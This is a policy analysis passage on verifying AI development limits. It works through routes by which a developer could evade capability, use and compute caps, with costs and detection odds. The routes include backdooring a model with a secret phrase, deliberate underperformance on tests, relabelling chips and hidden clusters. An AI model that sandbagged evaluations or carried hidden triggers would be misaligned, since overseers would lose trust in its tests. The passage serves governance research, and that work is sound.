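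Honest companies would get many such questions, since engineers change dozens of small things between one large run and the next. Some valuable improvements would also pass unnoticed. The 2022 correction that gave a 3.7-fold gain needs no new code, only a smaller model and more text, so the reviewer would have to examine a run's settings as well as its program. Improvements in training data are harder still to catch. Scher would have inspectors review them separately, but notes that they are difficult to define.

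A cheater could also have a friendly academic publish the method first, so that it counted as known. Article VIII would prevent this by banning publication. Under a cap that leaves research legal, the reviewer could only check whether the academic had enough chips to run the paper's experiments, and Barnett's figures suggest that the academic often would.

A project that also trains on its hidden chips avoids the check, but for now it can only do runs that fit in its own building, such as the month-long 10^24 run in a room of 1,000 unreported H100s. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in a little over four years the same room will be able to match a present-day 10^26 run in a month, and its owners will need a declared cluster much less.

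## The three limits compared, route by route

A hidden room of 1,000 chips would defeat all three limits, but most ways of evading them don't require one. In the table, detection is "in time" if the verifier can still deny the cheater most of the benefit.

| Route | Limits it defeats | Cost to the cheater | Physical trace | Other evidence | Detection in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
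| Fine-tuning and tools | Capability | 64 chips and 1,700 expert-written tasks | None | Training records, add-on files, invoices for tasks | Only if testers try similar training before approval |
| Underperformance in tests | Capability | One short training run | None | Training code, staff who know | At the first test if testers fine-tune on the right tasks, otherwise perhaps never |
| Distillation | Capability | A few hours on 1,000 chips | None | Training data, account patterns at the provider | Sometimes for a rival's model, rarely for the company's own |
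| Task-splitting | Use, and the research ban inside the capability rule | Time spent dividing and reassembling work | None on declared chips | Linked accounts, code repository, job logs | Within about a week if the provider links requests, hardly ever on private chips |
| Relabelling | All three | Income the chips could have earned | None | Plans, job logs, sudden shifts between categories | Slowly, because each case needs a judgment |
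| Undeclared clusters | All three | About $50 million per 1,000 chips | Chips, shipments, power, heat, buildings | Sales and payment records, staff | Probably at 50,000 chips, doubtful at 1,000, unlikely at 16 |
| Foreign cloud | All three, if the home law stops at the border | About $1.4 million for a 10^24 FLOP run | A visible data centre with an unknown user | Payments, customer lists, logins | Quickly where states share customer lists, slowly elsewhere |
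| Threshold games | Compute | Legal work and some wasted computing | None | Reused parameters, company registers, job logs | Yes, if the rule adds up related runs and companies |
| Small-scale research | Compute, and the other two if models do the work | About $400,000 for a server | One server | A new method in a later large run, staff | Not before the discovery, possibly before its large-scale use |

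Six of the nine routes leave no physical trace, because the company does the work on chips it has declared. These six include every route that defeats only the capability cap, and most are cheap. Cheating leaves physical evidence when it requires chips the cheater is not supposed to have, which happens far more often under the compute cap than under the other two limits. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project accordingly rates a deal that mainly limits computing as more enforceable than the group's own plan, which mainly limits algorithms.

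Several rows do not fit this pattern. Relabelling and threshold games both defeat a compute cap without extra chips. But threshold games are much easier to catch, because the verifier only has to add up figures that it can already demand. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* concludes that companies that split or modify workloads to avoid regulation can likely be detected, under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do. Relabelling is harder to catch because the figures add up correctly, so somebody has to judge what each job was for.

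Foreign cloud access leaves a large physical trace, but the trace identifies the cloud company, not its customer. Small-scale research needs extra chips, but too few to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites become unreliable for detecting data centers below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is more optimistic than the 50 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists began its own study, but an eight-chip server draws only about a thousandth of 10 megawatts.

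Even large numbers of chips can escape notice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had diverted about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases total only about 300,000, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of those in court. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggling never became public, even though the US government was trying to stop it.

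Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of verification. Tracking new chips should hold up better, and if it works, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. The eight treaty proposals they compared focus instead on chips that inspectors already monitor.

### A year of forbidden progress

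Suppose a limit takes effect on 1 November, just after the reference developer has finished its October model. The developer wants to make as much progress over the next twelve months as it would have made without the limit.

The more people who have to know about the cheating, the greater the risk of a leak. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide very rapid AI progress, includes this objection. For illustration, assume that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of reporting the cheating.

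The cheapest way to evade the capability rule is to disguise the October model as the January model, with a secret phrase that restores its full ability. For a model the size of GLM-5, training on 10 billion tokens of the January model's answers takes about four hours on 1,000 chips. That would cost $8,000 at the rental price Anthropic paid in 2024, or $80,000 for a model ten times larger. The company has to repeat this every quarter for its newest model. Researchers would notice that their assistant had improved, but managers could credit better agent software, so perhaps 20 people need to know about the disguise. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is about 21%.

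A disguise is useless under the use rule, because researchers may not use any model. The company could instead run an openly released model on 16 unregistered H100s, which cost about $800,000 and can complete about 700 software tasks a day. Engineers would submit the code as their own. However, everyone who uses the model would know about the violation and could report it. If 100 engineers share the cluster, each gets seven finished tasks a day, and the chance of at least one report within a year is 70%. Giving 1,000 researchers the same help would take ten clusters, costing $8 million, and the chance of a report would be 63% in the first month. The company would therefore have to give up either most of the progress or most of the secrecy.

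Under the compute rule, the company would evade the limit by mislabeling chips. It used to run capability research on 640,000 H100-equivalents and may now use only 50,000. It could divert another 117,000 to research by overstating the computing behind each token it sells, and 20,000 more by recording them as quality testing. Renting out those 137,000 would have earned about $2.3 billion a year at the 2024 price. With 187,000 research chips, the company could do as much research in a year as it used to do in three and a half months. If it complied, it would do about one month's worth, so a year of cheating gains it roughly two and a half months of progress at its old pace.

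That calculation assumes that progress is proportional to computing, but the gain is similar if progress is proportional to the square root of computing. The company would then make 3.4 months of progress by complying and 6.5 by cheating. To make the full year's progress, it would need 590,000 more chips, which would cost about $10 billion to rent. Even the smaller scheme would need researchers to run the experiments. If 300 of them realised how far the company had exceeded its allowance, there would be a 97% chance that someone reported it within the year.

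The next table lists what a verifier with access to tests and company records, but without an informant, might see.

| Time | Capability rule | Use rule | Compute rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 1 | A January-level test score, and a short training run that looks like compliance | Fewer experiments per researcher, as at any company that has just lost its AI tools | 50,000 research chips, and invoices that match the tokens sold |
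| Month 3 | Another disguised model with a score at the permitted level | Experiments recovering towards their old number | More chips per token sold than the serving code needs, if anyone measures |
| Month 6 | Better research code than the approved model usually writes | More code per engineer than people wrote before they had AI tools | Customer chips that stay busy when customer traffic falls |
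| Month 12 | Public models as good as they would have been without the rule | Public models somewhat better than unaided researchers would be likely to produce | Public models up to three months ahead of what the allowance would explain |

The entries for month 12 are weak evidence in all three cases, as unexplained gains in ability usually are.

Under the capability rule, the secret phrase may stay hidden all year, and the verifier's best chance of catching the company is the test itself. If the testers fine-tune each model and have a 50% chance each time of choosing a task that unlocks it, they have a 94% chance of exposing the company by the fourth test. This assumes that they vary the tasks. If they reuse the same ones, four tests are hardly better than one.

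Under the use rule, the verifier has to judge the engineers' output, while the 16 chips and everything typed into them stay hidden. An auditor could ask engineers to explain code they had signed, or to write something similar under supervision. Under the compute rule, the company mainly has to hide the true efficiency of its serving code. A surprise measurement could reveal that efficiency in the first month, before the company had gained much.

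### Combining routes, and combining limits

The compute rule looks weaker once the company combines relabelling or declared research with small hidden experiments. An eight-chip server running all year at 40% of peak speed can complete about 100 sets of experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. Experiments of that size were enough for about half of the improvements in Barnett's study. The company would try its ideas on the server and use the best in a declared run. A method that halves the computing needed for a result is worth as much to the company as another 50,000 research chips. The verifier would not see the server, and the declared run would stay within its limit.

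A compute cap alone would not prevent this, which is why Scher and colleagues combine chip controls with restrictions on research. If the reference developer faced both a compute cap and a use restriction, inspectors reviewing a large run for its size would also ask who wrote its code and where its methods came from. That would catch the combination at its last step, but the experiments would remain hidden, as would any improvement that needs no new code.

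Adding a capability cap to a use restriction helps against a different combination, distillation and unregistered chips. Under a use restriction alone, a company could distil its best model into a student, copy the student to 16 unregistered H100s and use it for research there without logs. Even a trillion-parameter student would fit in those chips' memory. If a cap also limited the ability of models outside monitored sites, inspectors could intervene while the company was still training the student on declared chips. A cheater could still download a model such as Kimi K2.7 Code, so the cap would make the hidden assistant worse but not eliminate it.

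A capability cap and a compute cap together make a disguised model less useful. The October model's inference counts towards the limit of 50,000 research chips whatever its test score, so the company has to use the model sparingly or mislabel the inference as well. If it mislabelled the inference, it would have to maintain two deceptions in different records. If the verifier had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the company would have a 25% chance of escaping both.

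Combining a use restriction with a compute cap adds little protection against relabelling, because both depend on the same definition of research. If an auditor accepts a research job as quality testing, the job escapes both limits. Pairing either one with a limit on the size of single runs would work better, since that limit applies whatever the run is for. No pair of limits does much about an undeclared cluster large enough for both the experiments and the training run, so the verifier still has to find the chips.

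### How much assurance is enough

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US deal with China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group estimates the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would, by the group's estimate, need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on the group's site disagreed, arguing that China might sign the deal and cheat simply because the deal slows the United States, which would benefit China even if its covert project failed.

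People who think inspectors are good enough for now usually have a domestic limit in mind. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how an American company divides its computing, although it would prefer auditors inside the company. It considers companies unlikely to physically tamper with their own data centres. It also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A domestic limit therefore doesn't have to last long, and a leak that takes several years to matter would hardly affect such a limit.

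Scher gives another reason to accept an imperfect regime. If frontier AI research became illegal, Scher expects that the effort put into it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave. This gives little reassurance about governments, since people running a state project have nothing to fear from that state's own courts.

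For agreements between rival states, the AI Futures Project wants verification hardware. Inspectors with laptops may not be enough, because a government can get into data centres and tamper with equipment before delivery. If two rival states made a deal before the hardware was ready, they might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

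Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that such hardware could prove, such as that certain chips do only inference, that they run a specific model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds this equipment, so it has an interest in these conclusions. It is running a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the mechanisms and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

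These proofs would help most with a compute cap. Proof that a model had passed its tests would not show whether it had underperformed on purpose. Proof that chips ran only inference would not show whether the answers went to a customer or a researcher, so enforcing a use restriction would still require somebody to read the work.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* also disputes the idea that hardware makes trust unnecessary, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial count of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying evidence. Friedman adds that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although the scenario has worldwide enforcement in place within about three years.

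Other critics doubt that anyone can police research without watching nearly everything. According to *The Closing Window*, a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research, whether or not it has a secret AI programme. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's network taps would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The plan allows some services to promise that they keep no user data, but it caps full protection at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run with no protection. The essay's author sees nothing that would hold either government to the promise. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that the plan would still work with far more protected use, and that surveillance would be worse in most alternatives.

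Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks Plan A violates the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Zvi calls the comparison with authoritarian states hyperbolic and thinks the real disagreement is about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, takes a similar view but doesn't know which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them much more open to a slowdown.

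Under the AI Futures Project's plan, companies publish their AI research so that none can hide a dangerous discovery. In the discussion of the group's announcement, one reader called instead for security clearances and criminal penalties for passing on new methods. A member of the group answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and either could use it in secret. The group concedes in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that limits on algorithmic progress are hard to run through tradable permits, which it proposes for some other parts of the plan. These limits would therefore leave more to officials' discretion.

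Good evidence is also of little use if the parties cannot agree how to respond to it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn on the job. American officials want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains no procedure for settling such disputes, other than each side destroying the other's data centres, which the plan deliberately places within range of attack. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation.

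According to Friedman, the group estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By its figures, this is far more likely than the deal being defeated by a covert project, and better detection would not remove most of the risk. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as mutual notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian clusters and crisis hotlines. But if governments wait to track new chips, more of them will reach unknown owners, and there will be more to find in the one-time search at the start of any later agreement.
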